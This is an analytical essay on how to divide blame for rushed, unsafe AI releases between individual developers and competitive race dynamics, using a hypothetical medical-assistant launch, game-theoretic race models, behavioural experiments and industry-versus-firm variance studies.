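# Dividing responsibility for AI safety failures between individual companies and the race they are in

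## What does it mean to blame the company, or to blame the race?

When a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it has finished testing it and harm follows, observers tend to explain the failure in one of two ways. Some blame the company, because its managers chose the launch date, overruled staff who wanted more time, or never paid for a proper safety team. Others blame the competition among developers, which rewards whoever is quickest, and they expect any company in that position to fail the same way sooner or later. People who blame the company usually ask for lawsuits, fines or new management, while people who blame the competition usually ask for rules that bind every developer.

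In a *rushed release*, a company puts a product into use before completing the tests or safeguards that it, or a competent peer, would normally require. A *firm-level account* attributes a failure to one company's own decisions, culture and leadership. Some writers call this account "agentic", a term unrelated to AI agents. A *structural account* attributes the failure to the incentives and rules that every company in the market faces. *Race dynamics* are the pressure to move faster and spend less on safety because rivals may reach the same goal first.

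Both accounts are common, and they often appear side by side. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over the next five years and says developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn it back. The article also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, as saying that employees who work on scaling up the models "are doing something wrong". Others, including President Trump, point to the threat of civil or criminal liability for companies that sell unsafe products. The pressure to earn back the spending fits a structural account, which blames the race, while liability fits a firm-level account, which blames the company. It is not obvious whether the two accounts conflict.

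### One launch, told twice

Suppose a developer, Alder, has built an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Alder's release policy sets aside three months for testing. After two months, a rival, Birch, announces that its assistant will go on sale in four weeks. Alder drops the third month, which its testers had reserved for drug interactions, and launches first. A week later, Alder's assistant tells a man on blood thinners that he can safely take a common painkiller, and he ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

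On one account, the launch was the company's failure. Alder broke its own policy. The head of testing asked in writing for the third month of testing, and the chief executive refused without telling the board. The company had enough cash to wait, and the tests it skipped covered the fault that hurt the man.

The same failure can also be blamed on the market. Pharmacies sign contracts for several years at a time, and they sign with whichever assistant arrives first. Alder's investors had made their next payment depend on the launch. No law required the third month of testing. Two other developers had shortened their tests the year before, and their customers never noticed.

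Both versions could be entirely true of the same launch, so people who argue over them probably disagree about something other than the facts.

### Cause, blame and prevention

Part of the trouble is that people use the word "responsible" to answer three different questions: what caused the injury, who deserves blame or must pay for it, and what change would prevent a repeat.

Lawyers call a factor a *but-for cause* if the harm would not have happened without it, and the injury has many such causes. Alder's decision kept the testers from finding the fault, and Alder would not have made that decision without Birch's announcement. Different contracts or a law on testing might also have kept the third month in place.

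Blame is narrower than causation. Although Birch's announcement is a but-for cause, announcing a launch date is ordinary business, and nobody would expect Birch to apologise for it. A company can also have to pay without being to blame, since some legal systems make manufacturers pay for the damage their defective products do even when they took proper care.

The body best placed to prevent a repeat may be different again. If Alder dismisses its chief executive and the successor faces the same pharmacies and investors, the successor may well cut a month too. A legislature could require three months of every company, though few people would blame it for the man's injury.

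In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts how responsible various actors are for addressing each of 24 risks. They defined responsibility by causal influence (how far the actor contributes to the harm), capability (whether it has the skills and resources to address the risk) and obligation (whether it ought to take the lead). On most risks, developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies such as governments and regulators both received a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Members of the public and others affected by AI received 2 or 3.

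A single score for all three dimensions makes it hard to tell which one an expert had in mind. One expert rated developers highly because they decide how a model is designed, which is a point about causes. Another gave governance bodies even more responsibility than companies because it is ultimately their job to protect the public, which is a point about duty. None of the three dimensions covers blame for something that has already happened, so a high rating for governments is not evidence that the experts would excuse a company.

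The word "structural" makes it easy to slide from explaining a failure to excusing the company. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people readily call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The word probably does sound that way, but a claim about causes does not settle who is at fault. The pharmacy contracts may explain why Alder launched early, and its chief executive may still have acted badly. Whether "someone else would have done it" excuses anyone is a separate moral question.

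### Why this company, and why this industry?

Even with blame set aside, people can give different causal explanations of one event without contradicting each other, because they may be answering different questions. As the philosopher Alan Garfinkel explained in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), an explanation answers a question, and "why did this happen?" nearly always means "why did this happen rather than something else?"

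*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger 2015) retells Garfinkel's main example, in which a teacher of fifty students decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. Saying that she wrote "a thoughtful and original final" doesn't adequately explain why, because ten students might have written thoughtful finals and nine of them would still have missed the A. The right explanation is that hers was the best. If the teacher had graded each student independently, any number of them could have gotten As, but the curve allows exactly one. Mary's talent explains why she got the A and Bob didn't, while the curve explains why there was only one.

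If we ask why Alder released an unsafe assistant when Birch did not, the answer has to be something particular to Alder, such as its chief executive, its finances or the weak position of its testers. Both companies faced the same pharmacies and the same absence of law, so those conditions cannot explain the difference between them. A different question is why developers of medical assistants keep releasing them too early, when makers of other medical products mostly do not. The temperament of Alder's chief executive cannot explain this, because the failures come from several companies with different chief executives. The answer has to be something that those companies have in common and the other manufacturers lack.

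Garfinkel also used the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, which is apocryphal according to *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a blog post on explanation. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers, "Because that's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why he robs at all, but Sutton explained why he robs banks rather than poorer targets. Companies can also answer a different question from the one asked. If asked why it skipped the drug-interaction tests, Alder may reply that Birch was about to launch. That explains the timing, but not why Alder, having decided to hurry, dropped those tests instead of, say, launching without the drug-interaction feature.

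Someone who prefers to blame the market has some freedom to choose a question that suits, but the facts limit which contrasts are available. If Birch's assistant turns out to give the same bad advice, the question "why Alder rather than Birch?" no longer applies, because there is no difference between the companies to explain. Explanations also differ in how well they survive small changes. Haslanger gives the example of a dog treat stuffed inside a ball that rolls down a hill into a gully. One could trace the treat's path to explain why it ended up in the gully, but "it was inside the ball" is the better explanation, because it would have held for a different treat, a stronger wind or a higher throw, and the owner can use it to decide what to do next time.

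Weber and Van Bouwel (2002), in *Can we dispense with structural explanations of social facts?*, defend using both individual and structural explanations, and argue that structural ones better explain certain contrasts between one social fact and another. They disagree with some social scientists, who have held that the best explanation of a social fact always refers to individuals. Using both kinds of explanation seems sensible for rushed releases too.

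### How a market can cause what a person decides

A sceptic can still object that markets do not launch products. Alder's chief executive ordered the launch, and if that decision was enough to bring it about, it is hard to see how the market also caused it.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit answered this objection with the example of a closed flask of water that is heated until the water boils and the glass cracks. Particular molecules, moving at particular speeds, broke the glass, and an explanation that traces them is a *process explanation*. But if those molecules had been elsewhere, others would have broken it. A *program explanation* cites the closed flask and the boiling water, which more or less ensure that some molecules or other will break the glass. Both the molecules and the boiling are real causes, although the boiling cracks the flask only by way of molecules.

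*Social structural explanation*, a survey of this literature, applies the model to people. Lisa is a feminist who dislikes housework, but she leaves her job because her husband earns more and childcare is expensive. A neighbour who believes that wives belong at home makes the same choice. Wages and childcare prices lead to the same result in both households despite the women's opposite beliefs. Similarly, one AI chief executive may be reckless, another may fear AI and think it safer for a careful company to be in front, and a third may just do what the investors want. If all three cut the third month, the market explains the cut better than their characters do.

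So the fact that a person made the decision does not refute a structural account, and market pressure does not mean that nobody decided. The analogy is limited, though, because chief executives, unlike molecules, can refuse. Evidence about what other companies did can therefore bear on whether a structural account is right. If several companies in Alder's position kept the third month and survived, then the market did not more or less ensure the cut, and the structural account of that release is weak.

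The curve in Mary's class guarantees that somebody gets an A, but not that Mary does. In the same way, competition might make it nearly certain that *some* developer will release too early while leaving open whether Alder will. I suspect many arguments about the AI race go wrong by moving from "it was bound to happen" to "they were bound to do it".

Jackson and Pettit describe a second way in which structure works, by shaping what individuals believe and value. If a falling slate makes a pedestrian jump into the road and a car crashes, we attribute the crash to the slate, not the pedestrian. Years of racing might likewise teach a company's engineers that two months is a normal length for testing. A careless culture would then be partly a product of the market, even though it looks like firm-level evidence. *Social structural explanation* reports that critics of this model answer that people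 also shape their surroundings. Their point has force for AI, where a handful of large developers set much of the pace that the others complain about.

Haslanger borrows a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A *triggering cause* makes a process happen now, while a *structuring cause* is whatever arranged things so that the trigger has this effect and not another. Birch's announcement triggered Alder's cut to testing. The structuring cause may be the pharmacy contracts, but it may equally be Alder's own habit of letting the sales department set launch dates, so it does not always lie in the market.

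### Structural risk in AI governance

The structural view entered AI governance largely through *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). Analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where people use a system unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that analysts using these categories focus only on the last step before the harm, and assume that changing one agent, such as a malicious user or an incautious engineer, would make the harm much less likely. They added a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

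The main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

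The example shows that incentives can contribute to a technical failure. It is weaker evidence for the assumption about changing one agent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list career pressure inside Uber as well as market pressure outside it, and they give no evidence that another company would have switched off its brake.

### What competition adds

Economists use the word *externality* for a cost of a decision that falls on someone other than the person who makes it. When Alder's assistant gives bad advice, Alder may lose some sales and perhaps a lawsuit, but the patient, his family and the hospital bear much of the cost, so Alder has too little reason to test. This would be true even if Alder had no rivals.

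In a *collective action problem*, two or more parties each do better by acting one way, though all would do better if none did. Alder can win the contracts by testing for two months if Birch tests for three, and loses them by testing for three if Birch tests for two. So both test for two months, and they share the market much as before, but with worse products. Saeri and colleagues see AI safety this way: a developer that slows down bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the safety benefits go to society at large.

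A *race to the bottom* is the same problem unfolding over time. One company lowers its standard, the others match it, and then another company undercuts the new standard. How far this goes depends partly on how close the rivals are and what customers can see. Economists have studied these effects with formal models.

Later lists of AI risks often include competition separately. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, "competitive dynamics" covers developers or states that race for advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts placed it among the five most severe risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would lead to catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, and about a 7% chance with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures.

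These figures are averages of opinion, and the experts may have had quite different countermeasures in mind. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the risks with the highest starting figures had the most room to fall. But that can't fully explain the drop for competition, because dangerous capabilities started higher, at 21.5%, and fell by about the same ten points, to 12%. The panel seems to have thought competition unusually open to remedy, which fits poorly with the common view that nobody can stop the race.

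The drawback of listing competition as a separate entry is that it does its damage through other items on the list, such as a developer releasing a dangerous capability too soon, so the entries overlap and adding them up would count some harm twice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, deal with this by treating organisational failure and competitive deployment as distinct pathways that can interact and may need different safeguards. Alder's launch would involve both pathways.

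## How does competition push a careful company towards an unsafe release?

A company can know that its product needs another month of testing, want to do the testing, and still find that launching now is its best move. A small calculation with Alder and Birch, the two developers of medical assistants, shows how this happens and when competitive pressure stops being a good explanation for an early launch.

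### Two companies, two speeds

Suppose two companies are competing for a set of pharmacy contracts worth $100 million. Each can be careful and finish its tests, or fast and skip some of them. If both make the same choice, each has a 0.5 probability of winning. If only one is fast, it wins with probability 0.8. Each fast company also adds 0.1 to the probability of a serious accident, which would cost both companies an amount L because frightened pharmacies would stop buying AI medical assistants from anyone.

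Weighting each outcome by its probability gives Alder's expected payoff:

| Alder's choice | Birch is careful | Birch is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 20 − 0.1L |
| Fast | 80 − 0.1L | 50 − 0.2L |

If Birch is careful, speed raises Alder's expected winnings from 50 to 80. If Birch is fast, speed raises them from 20 to 50. Either way Alder gains 30 and takes on an extra 0.1L in expected accident costs, so speed is the better choice, whatever Birch does, as long as L is below 300. Write V for the prize, w for the lone fast company's chance of winning and p for the accident probability that each fast company adds, and the condition becomes

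pL < (w − ½)V.

When L = 200, Alder gets 60 if it alone is fast, 50 if both are careful, 10 if both are fast and 0 if it alone is careful. Birch faces the same payoffs, so both hurry and get 10 each when they could have had 50. Game theorists call a game with this ranking of payoffs a *prisoner's dilemma*. This can happen even if neither company is reckless. Alder's chief executive may see that the outcome is bad for everyone, but if Alder alone switches to being careful, its payoff falls from 10 to 0.

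The contracts are worth 100 whoever wins them, so speed doesn't increase the two companies' combined revenue. The fast company gains 30 only because its rival loses 30, and the rival also bears half of the accident cost that the fast company adds. Someone who owned both companies would never hurry either of them.

If L = 400, hurrying still gains Alder 30 but costs it 40, whether or not Birch hurries. If Alder hurries anyway, the market isn't forcing it to. The reason must be something about Alder, such as a bonus tied to the launch date, a mistaken estimate of the accident risk, or a chief executive who badly wants to be first.

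The dividing line depends heavily on how much a head start is worth. If the only company to rush wins with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, it gains only 10 by rushing, and the line drops from 300 to 100. A company with L = 200 would then have no good reason to rush. A company's claim that it had to launch is therefore partly a claim about the market, which others can check by finding out how long contracts ran and how easily customers could switch.

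L measures only how bad an accident is for the *companies*. It includes any damages the law makes them pay, so liability is one way to raise L. It also includes whatever weight their managers give to a patient's suffering for its own sake. L can be small even when the harm to the public is huge.

### How much safety will a team give up?

Real companies can choose among more than two speeds. The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), lets each of n teams pick any level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

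A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Start with the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se to it. On the other hand, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and on those occasions the lower safety costs it ε. The gain and the loss balance at

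s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if that fraction is above 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, they choose total safety and the risk disappears. A larger μ, which means that skill matters more, also lowers the risk because a team gains less by skimping on safety.

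Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. For the same two teams at full enmity, the calculated risk of disaster is a half if nobody knows any team's capability, but two-thirds if each team knows its own or everyone knows everyone's. Teams that know they are weak take more risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. This is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a team with a narrow lead keeps almost none.

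This last formula is probably the most useful part of the model for judging a particular company, because it ties the pressure to something observable. A developer that was a year ahead when it skipped its tests can't easily blame the rival behind it. But the model assumes that one winner takes everything and that only the winner's safety matters, so it suits some races better than others. It fits Alder and Birch less well, because both can sell an unsafe assistant and injure their own customers.

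### More companies, and a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm splits scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. A firm can skimp on safety without anybody deciding to break a rule, simply by assigning engineers and computers to other work.

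If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway.

A firm can rationally join a race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 300, and otherwise earns its owner 100. A firm that builds it can expect 70 − 90 = −20, so it would be better off if nobody did. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, a firm that stays out still bears the risk and can expect −90. Joining the race with an even chance of winning gives 35 − 90 = −55. Joining is still better even if the newcomer's haste makes the disaster more likely, so long as the risk stays below 40%.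 Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The economists think this helps to explain why some heads of AI companies warn loudly about the technology while spending billions on it, and they may well be right. But the argument assumes that a firm's rival will stay in the race regardless of what the firm does. If the firm's own entry keeps its rival in the race, the comparison with −90 is wrong.

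The critical size also determines how extra resources affect safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can afford to spend more on both speed and safety, but past the critical size they make AGI more dangerous.

Whether more competitors mean more danger depends on how the danger arises. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold, and if anyone crosses it nobody survives. The danger in that game arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the group less reckless. Polborn is also one of the three economists behind the budget model, so the results differ because of the models' assumptions, not because the economists belong to different schools of thought.

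Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two forces that push a lab to hurry. Labs compete for a prize, and each lab bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe that its speed makes more likely (the *hazard externality*). In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting how much computing power each lab puts into research, they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 4%.

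If Gan removes the contest first, more than 90% of the gap in risk closes. If he removes the externality first, the contest accounts for less of the gap, and its average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the danger overvalues every advantage of speed, including the prize.

These numbers are weaker evidence about blame than they appear. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and finds that impatience and the externality can't explain a share that high. The strength of the contest is then set at whatever value makes up the difference. So anything else that makes a lab hurry, such as a founder's ambition or a careless board, would be counted as competition in this model.

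The models also differ on how much one company can achieve by slowing down. In the budget model, rivals also slow down if the company can commit convincingly to caution, and everyone may end up better off. Gan finds that rivals slow only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, though still more than the usual rhetoric about the race would suggest.

### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

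The race to build advanced AI is often called a prisoner's dilemma, as in the title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Critics object that this gets the incentives wrong. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by hurrying even if it is certain that the other will be careful. But someone who believes that hurrying could destroy their company or kill them may not think hurrying is better in that case.

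So far, each fast company in the Alder and Birch game has added its own accident risk. Suppose instead that the danger comes from the most advanced system in the world, so that one fast company creates a 0.1 chance of an accident and a second adds nothing. With L = 400, each company gets 50 if both are careful. If Birch is careful, Alder gets 80 − 40 = 40 by hurrying, so it prefers to be careful. If Birch is fast, Alder gets 50 − 40 = 10 by hurrying and 20 − 40 = −20 by being careful, so it prefers to hurry.

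It is now stable for both companies to be careful, and also for both to hurry. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for rabbits if either doubts the other. Promises matter much more in a stag hunt. In the original game with L = 200, Alder would hurry even if Birch truthfully promised to finish its tests, but here a believable promise from Birch would be enough for Alder to finish its own.

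At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and models two firms that push the technology forward, each deciding when to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on whichever firm is further ahead. When the risk is low compared with the profits from going further, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

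If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends, no later than the point where a firm would stop even if it optimistically assumed that its rival's technology was frozen. Each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. But if confirmation takes long enough, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster. And if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are in fact sensible.

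*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the timing of deployment, takes a more pessimistic view of shared risk. It argues that because the catastrophe would hit every player, it appears in everyone's payoffs and cancels out of the decision, so a bigger catastrophe deters nobody. In the altered game, this holds only when the other company is already creating the risk. If Birch is fast, Alder compares 50 − 0.1L with 20 − 0.1L, and L cancels. If Birch is careful, L doesn't cancel, because Alder's own haste would create the danger.

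Firms may also be able to restrain each other by threatening to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, and finds that the prospect of both racing later can give each a reason to go slowly now. In the model, evenly matched firms pause while their technology is a little beyond what safety research can handle but race once it is far beyond, so unfortunately the threat works best early on.

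Which game the companies are playing depends largely on the size of the danger compared with the prize. Suppose the outcome in which nobody builds AGI has a value of zero. A company whose rival has paused should then build only if the chance of success times the value of winning exceeds the chance of disaster times how bad disaster would be. For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building is no longer worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 10%. The threshold rises to 50% for a company that treats disaster as mere bankruptcy, and so no worse than winning is good.

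For ordinary product harms, like bad advice about painkillers, the prisoner's dilemma seems the better fit. Each company's product injures its own customers, and L is often small. For catastrophic risks that the company's leaders say they fear, the stag hunt fits better, and it gives companies less excuse for hurrying. A company in a stag hunt can justify hurrying only by what it expects its rivals to do, so it is fair to ask how it formed that expectation and whether it ever offered to let anyone check its promises.

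### When competition is good for safety

Most industries are competitive, but most don't routinely sell dangerous products. Aircraft makers compete, for example, and passengers still want safe planes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, starts from this point. If markets work well, and companies and customers both know how much harm to expect from a product, companies should invest the right amount in safety, because customers will avoid an unsafe product or pay less for it.

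The market, liability law and regulation all push companies to make their products safe, but each can fail. The market works only if customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, either before they buy or by seeing the harm afterwards. The company must also know how safe its own product is, care about its reputation over a long enough period, and be governed well enough that its managers don't gamble with that reputation. Finally, the harm must fall on people who can penalise the company, but a faulty car brake, for example, can kill a pedestrian who never bought the car.

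Askell and her co-authors argue that these conditions are weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and few could judge its risks if they did. In Alder's case, the pharmacies could see the launch date but couldn't know that the missing month of testing was the one for drug interactions. If they had known, the contracts might have gone to whichever company tested for longer, and competition would have pushed both companies to test more.

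This pressure also depends on a real advantage in being first, and Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that there may not be one. Late entrants can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. In the two-company game, this would put w close to one half and the dividing line close to zero. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can distort the timing of a release in either direction. When there is a first-mover advantage, firms may deploy too early, and this is more likely the more alike their technologies are. But firms may also hold back and let their rivals do the experimenting, so that too few enter.

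Where there is a collective action problem, Askell and her co-authors list five things that make cooperation easier:

- companies trust each other to cooperate;
- they gain a lot if all cooperate;
- a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much;
- a company that cheats alone doesn't gain much;
- everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

All of these except trust are payoffs in the two-company game. Trust can determine the outcome of a stag hunt, but it has no effect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each company hurries whatever it believes about the other.

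### What people and firms do when they compete

The reasoning so far concerns what sensible players would do, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had real people play. Participants played in pairs, each choosing every round between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The more often a player chose Unsafe, the higher the risk of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

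The data supported neither of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. In the fullest analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move.

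Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. This is the finding in the title, but the evidence for it is the weaker of the two. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the effect of being ahead was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Because every player had a rival, the experiment can show how people respond to the state of a race, but not whether racing makes them less safe than they would have been alone. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in AI much of the harm falls on others.

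For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design their own online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, each with a competitive group and a control group. About half the teams measured cheating or deception, and some measured donations or generosity. Huber, Dreber and colleagues ran 45 of the designs and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them.

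On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. The true effect varied between designs by more than that, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Only the half of the designs that the teams rated lowest for quality gave some evidence of harm.

This experimental result counts against any simple claim that competition corrupts people, so a structural account has to specify which kind of competition, and over what, does the damage. The result is weaker evidence about companies, because a few minutes of an online task for small stakes can't reproduce a year in which a company's survival seems to depend on a launch date. Companies that cut corners and win may also grow while the others shrink, and a one-off experiment can't detect that effect.

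The best comparison here from actual businesses is vehicle emissions testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. The law requires garages to fail cars that pollute too much, but drivers want to pass and can go to another garage next time. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. When a garage passes a car that should fail, the public breathes the extra pollution.

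The garages in this study all did the same job but had different numbers of rivals, so it can link leniency to competition, which a single case could not, though the link is still a correlation. The comparison with AI is loose in one respect, because drivers want a lenient test, while nobody wants an assistant that gives dangerous medical advice. The closer parallel is probably a feature that users like but that harms them or somebody else, such as an assistant that agrees with everything they say. There, too, the customer rewards the company for lowering its standards. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to lower standards where firms can't compete freely on price, which would leave leniency as one of the few things a garage can offer.

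### Companies that differ

Most of these models make the companies identical. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same payoffs, and Gan's three labs are identical. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* differ in capability, but they all have the same enmity towards each other and the same aversion to disaster. This simplification is reasonable for studying the general effects of competition, but it is a poor one for working out how much of a failure to attribute to competition, because it rules out in advance the other possible cause, differences in the companies' own priorities.

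Polborn's game lets players value the prize differently. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of risky activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. The pressure on careful players therefore comes from what one competitor is like, although to them it looks like a feature of the market, and it would ease if that competitor changed or left. This makes it hard to blame only the company or only the race.

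In the original Alder and Birch game, differences between the companies directly affect what they do. Suppose the contracts, the head start and the accident risk are the same for both, but Alder loses 250 from an accident and Birch loses 350, perhaps because Birch also sells to hospitals and has more to lose from a scandal, or because its founders are doctors. Alder then does better by hurrying and Birch by finishing its tests, whatever the other does. Birch loses the contracts four times out of five. Both companies face the same market, so the market can't explain why only Alder launched early. Finding out how much real companies differ requires studying them directly.

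## What evidence can tell a company's own failing from the pressure on everyone?

Investigators cannot rerun Alder's launch with Birch out of the market, so they have to rely on comparisons that come close to that test, five of which are useful.

| Test | What to compare | Result that points to the company | Result that points to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Companies under the same pressure | They behave differently | They behave alike |
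| Change over time | One company before and after a rival launches or catches up | Its caution stays as low as it always was | Its caution falls when the pressure rises |
| Replacement | The company and an ordinarily careful one in its position | The careful one would have waited | The careful one would have launched too |
| Internal records | The reasons managers gave before the launch and after it | Staff warned, a delay was affordable, and competition came up only later | Managers costed a delay and rejected it because of a rival |
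| Outside shock | Companies before and after an event that changes the pressure on all of them | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour changes across the industry |

### How business researchers measure spread

Business researchers have used the spread test for decades, though to study profit rather than safety. They wanted to know whether a business does well because of its industry or something about the business itself. Their main tool is *variance*, a measure of how far a set of numbers spreads around its average.

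Suppose Alder finished 60% of its planned tests before launch and Birch finished 70%, while two makers of heart valves finished 90% and 100%. The average is 80%, and the squares of the companies' distances from it add up to 1,000. If every company had matched its own industry's average (65% for the assistants, 95% for the valves), the total would have been 900. So 90% of the spread is between the industries, and 10% is between companies in the same industry.

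Without the valve makers, the only variation left is between Alder and Birch, so all of it counts as a difference between companies, even though both launched with about a third of their tests undone.

Three studies of American businesses started a long argument about profit. Schmalensee (1985), in *Do markets differ much?*, used data on manufacturers from a single year, 1975. Rumelt (1991), in *How much does industry matter?*, used four years of the same data. McGahan and Porter (1997), in *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?*, covered every sector except finance from 1981 to 1994. Bowman and Helfat (2001), in *Does Corporate Strategy Matter?*, set out their results side by side, and these are the shares of the variance in profitability:

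| Study | Industry | Industry's good and bad years | The particular business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmalensee | 19.5% | not separated | 0.6% (market share only) |
| Rumelt, without very small businesses | 7.3% | 8.9% | 47.2% |
| Rumelt, with them | 4.0% | 5.3% | 44.2% |
| McGahan and Porter | 18.7% | not separated | 31.7% |

Schmalensee and Rumelt disagree mostly because Schmalensee had one year of data and Rumelt had four. With data only from 1975, Schmalensee couldn't tell whether a business that did well was good or just lucky. He therefore had only market share as a measure of what was special about a business, and about four-fifths of the variance remained unexplained. Rumelt could identify the businesses that did well repeatedly, and could see that much of the industry effect was temporary. In his smaller sample, which has almost exactly as many businesses as Schmalensee's, the lasting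 and temporary industry effects add up to 16.2% of the variance, not far below Schmalensee's figure.

McGahan and Porter got a large industry share partly because they looked beyond manufacturing, where industry accounts for less of the variance than it does in services, retail or hotels. The result also depended on their method. When they analysed the same data by adding one factor at a time, the industry share was between 6.8% and 9.4%. Other researchers then kept adjusting the technique, and Wang and Coff suggest in *On the Matter of How Much Industry Matters* that some may have wanted a different answer.

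Vanneste (2017), in *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?*, pooled 18 samples from 16 studies. Industry accounted for 8% of the variance in business performance, the parent corporation for 14% and the particular business for 36%. Because variance uses squared distances, it exaggerates the difference between large and small effects. The business effect is more than four times the industry effect when measured in variance, but only about twice as large in standard deviations.

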